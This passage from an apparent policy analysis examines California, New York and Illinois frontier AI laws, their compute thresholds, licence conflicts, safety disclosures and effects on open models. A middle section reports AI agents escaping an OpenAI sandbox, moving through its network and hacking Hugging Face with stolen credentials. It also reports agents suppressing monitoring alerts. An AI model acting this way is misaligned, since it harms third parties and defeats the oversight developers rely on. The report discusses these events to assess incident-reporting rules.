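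If compliance costs changed what developers do, some would probably keep their training compute just below the threshold of 10^26 operations. A cluster of models at around 9 × 10^25 operations, with few just above 10^26, would suggest avoidance. Such a cluster would be hard to detect because developers don't have to disclose their training compute and outside estimates are rough. Clearer evidence would be a non-profit cancelling a training run and citing the compliance paperwork as the reason. No university or non-profit appears to have trained a model this large, so this effect is conjecture, and the developers it would apply to may not exist yet.

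### Thresholds that catch more developers

Reason Foundation argues that SB 53 works because it is narrow. It covers few developers and requires them to disclose information rather than get approval before release, which leaves room to experiment. If that is right, the law's effect on research depends on whether it stays narrow.

Cheaper computing could widen the laws' reach without any change to their text. If the price of an operation halved every two years, a training run that costs $140 million today would cost $35 million in four years and about $9 million in eight. New York's universities could then afford one with a grant the size of Empire AI's. Epoch AI projects that more than 200 models will exceed the threshold by 2030, and the Center for Data Innovation complains that the threshold was meant for only a handful. It also sees no strong technical basis for the figure, which comes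 from President Biden's 2023 executive order. No model on the market had reached it at the time.

Legislators could also lower the threshold. Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less compute, and Reason Foundation says that this efficiency often doubles every 16 months. Four years is three doublings, so a developer could then match the ability of today's threshold model with

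10^26 ÷ 2^3 ≈ 1.25 × 10^25 operations.

To make the law track models' ability, a legislature would have to lower the threshold to about that level. Llama 3.1-405B took three times as much compute, and Inkling slightly less. Kimi K3, with its 104 billion active parameters, would exceed the new threshold after about 20 trillion tokens of training, less than half of what Inkling was trained on. Future open-weight models like those academics already download would therefore fall under the law, and researchers would be worse off if developers stopped releasing them.

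In California, such a proposal would probably appear first in the Department of Technology's yearly review of the law's definitions. The department must consider input from academics, the open-source community, industry and government, as well as the thresholds in federal law and international standards. It must also follow a federal definition where that fits the purposes of SB 53.

Academics and open-source developers thus have a right to be heard but no veto. The department cannot change the definitions itself, so the legislature would have to pass a new bill, and researchers could object again then. This makes a sudden drop in the threshold unlikely. The European Commission, by contrast, can amend the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations by delegated act, which is faster than passing a new law.

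The Center for Data Innovation would prefer a federal definition based on what models can do. That could exempt large but harmless models and cover small but dangerous ones. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that critics of SB 1047 faulted a compute threshold for covering the first kind and missing the second. But while a developer can estimate training compute in advance with one multiplication, nobody can measure a model's abilities before training it. Under a capability-based definition, a research group might have to begin an expensive run without knowing which rules would apply, and that uncertainty could discourage it more than a crude compute threshold would.

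Published projections support the claim that the laws will cover more models. The further claim that this would reduce research is conjecture, especially since a new entrant with little revenue would have only the basic duties. Evidence for that further claim would be stronger if a state lowered its coverage threshold and the newly covered groups then released fewer models than similar groups just below it.

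### Different rules in different states

The three states' laws differ in well-documented ways, such as their reporting deadlines and the Illinois audit. Connecticut has a narrower law that focuses on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers, as Tam explains in *United States*, an article for the law firm Baker McKenzie. Each additional law costs money to follow and adds legal uncertainty.

Keith reports that Matt Schruers, the technology trade association head, argued at the December panel that inconsistent rules burden smaller businesses most and could lead some services to withdraw from difficult states. A company that offers a model through an interface can try to block customers in one state, but an open-weight developer can't control where people take copies of the weights. In practice, that developer may have to satisfy the strictest state or not release the model at all.

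For now, the three frontier laws are too similar for this to be a strong objection. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, their definitions, requirements and enforcement are nearly identical. A company can write one framework for all three, as OpenAI has done. Crowell & Moring reports that OpenAI released its Frontier Governance Framework, designed to match the three states' rules, on the day the Illinois House passed SB 315.

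Larger claims about a "patchwork" of state AI laws mostly concern other subjects. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to the trade association's count in Broadband Breakfast. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* identified 276 state laws from 2023 to 2025 that relate to AI, including budgets and bans on AI-generated child abuse material. Only 33 of them regulate how private businesses develop or use AI, according to Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth*, an opinion article that draws on the same survey. The trade association also estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. That estimate rests on the association's own assumptions and does not measure effects on research, since about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI.

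The objection would be stronger if later states wrote different definitions. Reason Foundation describes a Michigan bill with no compute threshold, which would cover any organization that had spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. That $5 million buys less than a twentieth of the operations at the current threshold. Reason Foundation also warns about New York's special rules for expensive and distilled models, but the state has since removed them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that states still disagree about definitions and scope, and that such details have often held up legislation.

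A single federal law might not be better for open research. Anthropic's draft bill would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. But according to Baker Botts, it would let the Department of Commerce ask a federal judge to halt a model that posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of catastrophe. None of the three state laws includes this power. An open-weight developer might reasonably prefer three similar disclosure laws to one national law that could stop a release.

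How much these differences will hinder research is conjecture. If the problem becomes serious, evidence should be fairly easy to find, because a licence that excluded people in New York or Illinois, or a download page that blocked them, would be public. The first chance to look for such evidence comes after 1 January 2027, when both states' laws take effect.

### A state law that conflicts with open-source licences

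California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942), which is separate from its frontier law, requires providers of widely used generative AI systems to put hidden markers in the images, video and audio that people make with them, so that others can tell where the content came from. A provider that licenses its system must require the licensee to keep the marking function, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has disabled it.

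Companies that license software to a few business customers can revoke a customer's licence for removing the markers. Open-source licences usually don't allow this because they are perpetual and irrevocable. The Apache 2.0 licence, which many AI developers use, describes its grant of copyright as "irrevocable". If a company posts an image model under that licence and a user in Ohio removes the code that adds the markers, the company has to revoke a licence it has promised never to revoke. To avoid the conflict, it would need a more restrictive licence from the start, and then programmers who build on the model could no longer be sure of keeping their right to use it.

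In 2026, the legislature considered amending the act through another bill, SB 1000. The draft that open-source developers saw kept the revocation rule. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source software, joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs in asking for changes. They argued that revocation was unnecessary because the act already applies directly to anyone who modifies and deploys a system. They proposed that California follow the European Union's code of practice on AI transparency, under which open-source developers need only describe good practice in their documentation.

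Governor Newsom had separately asked legislators to fix a different part of the act, on labels that large online platforms must display, according to R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion*. It is unclear whether the legislature accepted the coalition's request on licences before the 2026 session ended. Comparing the two texts confirms that the rule conflicts with the licences. The claim that the rule has caused a developer to withhold a model is still conjecture, and GitHub names no such case.

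Legislators did respond to a similar complaint about another law. California's Digital Age Assurance Act of 2025 required operating system providers to collect users' ages at account setup. Volunteers maintain many versions of the open-source system Linux, often without central user accounts. Legislators revised the rules after open-source groups objected (Slater, 2026, *Supporting Openness & Safety*). The revised bill excludes distributors whose licences let people copy, redistribute and modify the software.

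Slater argues that a developer's duties should depend on what it knows and controls. He says legislators too often assume that one company can govern everything that happens to its product. The revocation rule in SB 942 makes that assumption, but revoking a licence does nothing to copies the developer can't reach. Slater still doesn't think open projects should be exempt from regulation in general.

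Control alone would be a poor basis for regulation, however. A developer chooses to give up control when it posts a model's weights, so its duties would be lightest for the one kind of release that nobody can reverse. The developer's knowledge matters more, because it can test its model before release and learn much of what others could do with it. On this view, it is fair to require developers to test a model and disclose the results before posting the weights, but not to require them to monitor every copy afterwards.

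The frontier laws mostly fit that description. They require a transparency report by the day of release, and after that the developer has to report only the incidents it learns about. They would fit it less well if a court decided that a laboratory became a frontier developer by lightly fine-tuning someone else's model. The laboratory would then have duties for a model whose original training it did not control or see.

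## Have the laws increased what AI companies publish about safety?

So far the increase looks small. California's SB 53 has led at least two large developers to write new compliance documents, but the leading companies already published safety frameworks and model reports before the law took effect on 1 January 2026. The most revealing disclosures of 2026 concerned AI agents that broke out of company test systems, and SB 53 probably required few of them, if any. The evidence comes only from California, because most duties under the New York and Illinois laws start in 2027 or later.

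### What companies published before and after the law

California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53's findings that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the publication of frameworks as an industry practice (the findings are reprinted in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of legal rules and example cases). They complained that some developers reported too little or reported inconsistently.

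*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected every public version of the frameworks of twelve developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the South Korean company Naver. Brookings estimated that SB 53 covers five to eight companies. That estimate is rough, since Brookings also thought no model had yet reached the compute threshold, which conflicts with Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3. Still, the comparison suggests that more companies publish a framework than SB 53 requires to do so.

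Anthropic's compliance framework is the clearest example of a document that exists because of the law. The company already had a voluntary framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy. It announced the new one in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. In the new framework, Anthropic promises to publish a list of changes, with reasons, within 30 days of any material update. Zhu found that this promise follows the statute almost word for word. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework also exists because of the law.

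SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it publishes under the law, but a promise that appears only in the company's older voluntary policy may not be enforceable in the same way. Because Anthropic's framework and voluntary policy are separate documents, the public has to compare them to tell which commitments the law requires the company to keep.

It is harder to credit the law with transparency reports, because existing system cards and model cards can satisfy it, as Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) noted. OpenAI released a safety report with its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, but it had issued similar reports for years. A company that had released models without such reports and began publishing them in 2026 would be much better evidence of an effect.

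European law also complicates the comparison. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to maintain a safety framework and send each update to the EU's AI Office. A company that rewrote its framework in late 2025 may have been preparing for both the state laws and the EU code.

A repeated survey such as the Foundation Model Transparency Index, whose 2024 scores helped to justify the law, could show whether disclosure rose overall. According to Zhu, its successive editions show an early improvement and then a decline. But *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) came out in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, and no 2026 edition appears to exist yet, so for now the index can serve only as a baseline.

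### How companies revise their frameworks

A framework is useful to outsiders only if they can tell when its commitments change. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive framework versions and checked whether the company's own account of each revision disclosed each material change.

Zhu found that 64% of material changes were silent by a strict measure and 30% by a lenient one. The strict measure counts a change as silent if the company's account doesn't reveal what changed, while the lenient measure does so only if the account doesn't mention even the general subject. For example, if a company drops one of three outside tests and announces only that it has "updated its approach to evaluation", the change is silent by the strict measure but not by the lenient one. Three quarters of the changes Zhu traced weakened or removed a commitment. By the strict measure, 70% of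 weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

SB 53 requires a company to justify a material change to a document, but not to list what it altered. Zhu proposes requiring the list as well.

The legal duty has added little to how Anthropic discloses revisions, and the company is more open about changes to its voluntary policy than about changes to the framework it publishes under SB 53. For the voluntary policy, it has published a marked-up copy of every revision since version 2.2, showing each change in wording. The SB 53 framework went through four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. Anthropic lists the changes but has removed the three earlier versions from its website, so readers can't check the list against them.

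Zhu's percentages need some caution. A Claude language model helped with the first round of coding, and its developer, Anthropic, is one of the companies in the study. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually and accepted the rest after a spot check of 45. Three more runs of the same model gave similar results, but no second person coded the data independently. The sample also includes many framework versions from before 2026, so it shows how companies usually revise their frameworks, not how SB 53 changed that.

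The latest index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, similarly found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development at certain danger points, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. This fits the conjecture that companies promise less once their promises are binding, but competition could explain it equally well.

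### An early accusation under SB 53

Published frameworks let outsiders accuse a company of failing to follow its own commitments. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies' policies, claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI had placed GPT-5.3-Codex in the high-risk category, but the Midas Project found no sign that the company had put those safeguards in place before releasing it. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. The company conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and pointed to its safety report for the model, which set out a narrower reading.

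Before 2026, this would have been a dispute about a company's voluntary policy. Under SB 53, a proven breach could bring a penalty of up to $1 million. But the company wrote the ambiguous clause and then interpreted it in its own favor in a report released with the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) had warned that the law leaves unclear what counts as violating one's own framework. A court could settle that, but California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, appears to have brought no case over GPT-5.3-Codex, and no penalty under SB 53 seems to have been announced so far.

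### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious test of the reporting rules came in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computers. It ran the agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only internet access was through an internal service that fetched software packages.

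The agents found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to move through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. According to OpenAI, they reasoned that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to their test. They broke into its systems with the help of stolen credentials. The state says about 700 agents took part over two and a half days.

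SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and the attack partly resembles each of them.

| Kind of incident | What fits | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a frontier model's weights, or theft of them, that leads to death or injury | The agents gained unauthorized access to another company's systems | Any reported injury, or any sign that they took a frontier model's weights |
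| A catastrophic risk that materializes | Models carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and escaped their developer's control | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control of the agents | Any reported injury |
| Deception of the developer that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | The agents got round OpenAI's controls | Clear evidence that they did it by deceiving OpenAI |

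The fourth kind is the closest match. The law's exception is probably narrower than KQED reports. KQED says the law expressly excludes the sort of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exception covers "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and the behavior is deception. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, and nobody told the models to leave the sandbox, so the exception might not have helped the company.

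A better reason to think OpenAI had no duty to report is that exploiting a software flaw isn't obviously the same as deceiving a developer. OpenAI could have had a duty to report if the agents also disguised their activity from its monitoring. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's models try to deceive monitors, and OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. But SB 53 probably didn't require a report based on the public facts about the July attack.

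*Deviant Machines* (2026), a study of misbehavior by AI systems, suggests that the gap is general. Nearly every incident it examines appears to fall outside the California definition, although the study does not include a legal analysis of each one. Governor Newsom also seems to have seen a gap, since in September he asked experts how to redefine critical safety incidents to include "loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack", according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026).

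### Who told the public

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it, and described it publicly on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected the attack to its own test. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July. It later published a technical report and independent reports on the incident.

Even if SB 53 had applied, the public would have learned less from the disclosures it requires, and later. Counting from 21 July, OpenAI would have had until 5 August to send a confidential notice to California's Office of Emergency Services. The public would have had to wait for the anonymized summary due from January 2027.

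No law required OpenAI to disclose the attack, but the company was under pressure because its victim had already published an account and investigators might have traced the attack back to OpenAI. When an agent escapes without breaking into anyone else's computers, there is no outside victim to report it. When KQED wrote about the attack, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had disclosed escapes of this kind. The others may have had no escapes, failed to detect them, or chosen not to disclose them. California requires a hacked company to disclose a data breach, but no comparable rule requires an AI developer to disclose that its model carried out the hack.

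Companies also fail to notice incidents. *Deviant Machines* points out that OpenAI's monitors covered only 20% of the samples in the training runs behind two of its reported cases. Anthropic's first search of its records missed one of four incidents. SB 53's reporting period starts when a developer discovers an incident, so a company that looks less carefully will have fewer incidents to report.

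In August, OpenAI asked California to close part of this gap by requiring monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation for attacks on third parties, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The request may be partly self-interested. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the head of an AI control company who thought such rules could protect large firms by raising costs for smaller ones. OpenAI said its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", so mandatory monitoring could burden research more directly than the present disclosure rules do.

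### California's lawsuit

Fifteen other states demanded more information from OpenAI in early August (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Bonta subpoenaed the company in September and sued it on 16 November under California's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, an old legal claim against conduct that endangers a community. He alleges that OpenAI tested models without adequate safeguards, knowing they were dangerous, and misled the public about their safety.

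The investigation has revealed more about the number of incidents than SB 53 has. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure counts losses of control, not attacks on outsiders. The Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô reports in *California kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng* (2026) that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of them, which would be about a third.

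Even this count may be incomplete. Bonta's office says OpenAI has not answered some of its detailed questions (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI denies being secretive. Its spokesman said it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, and that the state was singling it out over something every major laboratory faces (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). In September the company had also adopted a policy of disclosing such incidents even when it was unsure of their significance (Mint, *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*). No court has ruled on the allegations.

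The state's claim relies on the Unfair Competition Law, which covers "unlawful" business practices, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle support it. But the reported allegations center on misleading statements and unauthorized access. Bonta wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53, although he may be able to prove far more violations. He also wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make the company give up profits from the alleged misconduct.

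### What stays confidential

An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required companies to disclose more. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, legislators narrowed some kinds of critical safety incident to those that cause harm, removed assessments of internally used models from the public disclosure rules, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

The second change keeps some of the most useful information from the public. The confidential summaries on internal use cover risks from unreleased models, and the Hugging Face attack involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Companies can also redact details from the documents they publish.

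Confidentiality has some advantages, since a detailed account of how an agent escaped could help someone else's agent do the same, and companies may be franker with officials than with the public. But a summary of an assessment can leave out working exploits. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests that developers reuse the confidential reports for public disclosure and redact the sensitive parts. After the initial setup, this should take fairly little extra work, since they already have to write the reports.

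Officials may also struggle to use the reports they receive. In February 2026, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*, the Office of Emergency Services had not yet released its official reporting system and was giving companies contact details instead. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the office has no clear power to make a company change its behavior, and that the attorney general has no clear mandate to step in unless someone has broken the law. A report of alarming but lawful conduct might therefore lead to no action. Nobody outside the state government and the companies yet knows how many incident reports have been received.

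### Proposals for more disclosure

Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in 2025 that SB 53 was too weak to serve as a federal standard, partly because companies choose their own commitments. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) similarly criticizes the law for providing "disclosure of intentions" without verifying compliance. The law's first year partly supports this criticism. Outsiders can read what OpenAI promised to do about GPT-5.3-Codex, but the law gave them no independent finding on whether OpenAI kept those promises.

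*Trust but Verify*, a November report from the Carnegie Endowment with Scott Singer as lead writer, is more favorable. It treats SB 53 as a first step that lets companies design their own safety practices while government verifies their claims. The report calls for stronger outside evaluation, fuller reporting of serious incidents to the government, and state preparation for AI systems that automate AI research. Several contributors have since joined organizations with a stake in the outcome, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services.

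Carnegie's approach depends on the verification half, which is less developed. In September Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organizations, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. His expert panel went further on 18 November, recommending mandatory independent testing, a wider range of reportable incidents and a reporting deadline of 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The Hugging Face attack would have fallen within the law under a wider definition of reportable incidents, but not under a shorter deadline alone.

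None of these recommendations is law yet. Wiblin notes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the legislature returns on 7 December and that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to follow through. Most of the proposals would give the state more information. Whether outside scientists would learn more depends on how much of the new evidence the state publishes.

### Protection for outside testers

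Scientists outside the companies can also produce safety information by testing the models. None of the three laws appears to give them the safe harbor that Bommasani and colleagues had recommended.

Suppose a doctoral student tests a closed model through its public interface and finds a reliable way to get help with a cyberattack. SB 53 doesn't forbid the student to publish the finding. But the company's terms of use may prohibit such tests, and the law gives the student no defense if the company closes the account or sues. A safe harbor for good-faith research would provide one. The student would need this protection less when testing a downloaded open-weight model.

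Evaluators who work with a company's permission have a conflict of interest, because the company usually hires them and it decides whether they see its next model. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Assembly member who wrote the auditor registry law, has called attention to this conflict, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories. Evaluators may soften a critical report or leave it unpublished, even if nobody asks them to.

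California's whistleblower rules don't help these evaluators much, because legislators removed contractors from the protections while drafting SB 53. Even for employees, the penalty for violating the protections is only $10,000 per violation, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Newsom's panel wants to extend the protections to contractors and former employees, and to consider having the state assign evaluators to companies, which would make evaluators less dependent on a company's goodwill. Evaluators would still need a right to publish their findings, since a company could otherwise use a confidentiality agreement to keep a critical result private.

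## Have open models and academic research declined since the laws passed?

Open models have not obviously declined. Developers in the United States, China and Europe kept releasing weights after Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and in October 2026 Meta released what it calls the most powerful open-weight model from any American company. AI companies publish less about their largest models than they once did, but that change began well before SB 53. No study appears to have estimated the effect of any of the three laws on open releases, company papers or academic work, and it would be hard to do so well this soon.

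### What a fair test needs

Testing for a decline requires a measurable outcome, such as the number of open-weight releases, the delay between a model's launch and the release of its weights, or the number of papers from covered companies. A company that released the weights of five small models but withheld those of its largest would look more open by the first measure, even though scientists who study the most capable models would be worse off.

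Estimating a law's effect also requires a comparison group. For example, covered developers might release 30% of their new models openly before the law and 15% afterwards, while similar developers outside the law go from 50% to 45%. The covered group's share falls by 15 percentage points, but the other group's fall suggests that 5 of those points would have been lost anyway, leaving 10 that could be attributed to the law. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law, which is a strong assumption for companies as different as OpenAI and a small start-up.

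Developers that train models with just under 10^26 operations would be a better comparison group than developers outside California, because a company in Beijing or Paris can fall under California's law if Californians can use its models. But developers just below the threshold compete with the covered ones. If Meta stopped giving away its best models, a smaller rival might see an opportunity and release more of its own, and a study comparing the two would then exaggerate the law's effect.

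Timing also makes the laws' effects hard to isolate. California was debating SB 1047 in 2024, so a cautious company could have changed its plans long before SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The European Union's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, eight weeks before Newsom signed SB 53. A researcher who found fewer releases from that autumn onwards would struggle to separate the EU's effect from California's.

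There are also very few companies to study. Brookings roughly estimated that SB 53 covers five to eight. In a comparison of six covered developers with six others, if three of the twelve cut back on open releases for reasons unrelated to the law, all three would be covered developers in 20 of the 220 possible combinations, or one in eleven. So even if half the covered companies cut back and none of the others did, the difference would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

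Any effect on open models is hard to detect because most of the companies likely to be covered never routinely released the weights of their largest models. Masnick (2026) points out in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that Anthropic has released no open-weight models. OpenAI and Google have recently released only smaller ones. Meta and xAI are therefore the main companies that could have stopped releasing flagship weights. With two companies and one year of one law to study, failing to detect an effect is very weak evidence that there isn't one.

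### Open-weight releases in 2025 and 2026

In the summer before Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, xAI released Grok 2, and Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai released large open-weight models in China. Swiss public universities published Apertus, a fully open model with 70 billion parameters, that September.

Developers continued to release open models after the signing. The Allen Institute for AI released Olmo 3 in November 2025, and the French company Mistral released Mistral Large 3 in December. An Epoch AI dataset lists DeepSeek-V3.2 and Z.ai's GLM-4.7 in December, Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, GLM-5 in February, and both Kimi K2.6 and Google's Gemma 4 in April. Kimi K3 and the American model Inkling followed in July, and Meta made two open releases, in August and October.

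These models are a selection of well-known ones, and probably none exceeded the legal threshold. They show that developers below the threshold kept releasing open models, but few critics had predicted that the laws as enacted would make them stop. They cannot show whether a developer would have released a larger model openly without the laws.

American developers have lost ground to Chinese ones. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites Hugging Face figures showing that Chinese open-weight models accounted for 41% of downloads in the year to February 2026, and American ones for 36.5%. Developers had built 151,448 derivative models on Alibaba's Qwen family, 2.6 times as many as on all of Meta's models. Among releases with more than 20 billion parameters, 81% of the Chinese models had one of two very permissive licences, compared with 29% of the American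 ones.

The shift to Chinese open-weight models started too early for SB 53 to have caused it. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models handled 1.2% of tokens in late 2024 and nearly 30% at their peaks in 2025. The report that gives these figures attributes the models' success largely to price. Any company with servers can host an open model, so competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing.

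### How far open models trail closed ones

If American companies had stopped releasing strong open models and nobody had replaced them, the best open models should have fallen further behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI measures this gap with its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the last date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better than that day's best open model. The average lag was four months.

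For example, the open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026, while Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 on 18 November 2025. Taken at face value, these scores put K2.6 at least five months behind. Because both scores are uncertain, however, Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the older model in at least 5% of simulated re-runs of the data. This allowance reduces the average lag from six months to four.

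Epoch AI had earlier put the average at three months, for January 2023 to October 2025. Other estimates measure different things:

| Estimate | Period or date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | General capability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General capability | 4 months (6 by the stricter rule) |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Leading American closed models and open competitors | Just over 4 months |
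| UK AI Security Institute | 2025, then the latest estimate | Chinese open models on cyber tasks | 6 to 10 months, then 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber capability | 6 to 7 months |

The Mozilla figure comes from Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, the British one from the Manhattan Institute, and the last from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Together they show no clear trend, since Epoch AI's general estimate rose by a month while the British estimate for cyber tasks fell.

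Even a clear trend in the lag between open and closed models would be weak evidence about the effects of state law. The lag grows when closed models improve faster, even if no one withholds an open model. Chinese companies made most of the leading open models, so they could keep the lag short even if every American developer stopped releasing them. Epoch AI also thinks its figure may understate the lag, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed laboratories sometimes don't release their best models.

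### The reasons companies give

Meta is the most important case because it went from opening its flagship models to closing one, then partly reversed course. In July 2025, before SB 53 became law, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source, citing the safety risks of superintelligence (Fortune, 2025).

Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 without open weights, a first for the company, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta limited outside developers' access to a private preview for selected partners, but said it hoped to open later versions.

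On 10 August Meta released Muse Glimmer, a family of open-weight models small enough for a laptop (Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). The same day, Zuckerberg wrote in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* that the company would resume open releases now that its new AI division was "up and running", which suggests that the pause was related to reorganization. He also complained that American laboratories face more restrictions on training data than foreign ones and wanted policy on distillation to change.

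He doesn't list state frontier laws among his reasons. He doesn't say which restrictions on training data he means, but SB 53 doesn't limit what data a developer may use. He also warns against any policy that delays American releases, "even by a month". SB 53 imposes no waiting period, and his remark is about cooperation between laboratories and the federal government.

On 15 October, Meta released an open-weight version of Muse Spark with 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active (CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*). By the rule of thumb, the model would need about 400 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations, so it is probably below the threshold, though reinforcement learning adds uncertainty. According to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026), Meta gave the model extra safety training because outsiders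 can modify it, and said the model had passed release criteria based on its own safety framework.

The open version came about six months after the closed one, a longer delay than for Llama 3.1, whose weights Meta released at launch. Meta had lobbied against New York's RAISE Act and had an obvious motive to blame a state law for the delay, but it did not do so publicly. Its lawyers may still have raised the subject, but Meta's silence suggests that the law was not a major obstacle.

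OpenAI postponed the release of its gpt-oss models in July 2025. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company needed to run more safety tests because it could not take the weights back after release. OpenAI released the models the following month. Altman did not mention state law, and no state frontier AI law was in force yet.

Alibaba offers its largest Qwen models only through an interface, but SB 53 is unlikely to be a reason. Alibaba released Qwen3-Max this way in early September 2025, before Newsom signed the law. Epoch AI estimates that training the model took about 1.5 × 10^25 operations, less than a sixth of the law's threshold. Alibaba has a large cloud business, so it more likely wants to sell access.

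xAI's Grok 3 is the one model that fits the critics' prediction reasonably well. It probably exceeds the threshold, and xAI appears not to have released the weights as promised. But Musk repeated the promise in February 2026, after SB 53 took effect, so the law had not made him abandon the plan publicly. Neither xAI nor Musk appears to have blamed the law for the delay.

### Competition, copying, misuse and federal policy

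Competition explains more of this record than state law does. A company that releases its best weights lets rivals sell the same model without paying for the training. Zuckerberg wrote that even a two-month lead is extremely valuable, which is a good reason to keep a new model closed for at least that long. But a company that is behind can gain by releasing its weights, because free weights attract developers who might otherwise build on a competitor's model. These motives could explain why Meta kept its new flagship closed and later opened a version of it, since the law did not change between the two decisions.

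The Manhattan Institute names fear of distillation as one reason the leading laboratories don't open even their older models. When rivals distill a model through an interface, the company can block suspicious accounts, but once it has published the weights, they can generate as much training data as they like on their own machines. This explanation is plausible, though the institute is also promoting its own proposal to give companies an antitrust exemption in exchange for regular open releases. How much Chinese developers gain from distillation is disputed. Masnick doubts that Moonshot could have distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 for Kimi K3, since Fable 5 had been available for only a short time.

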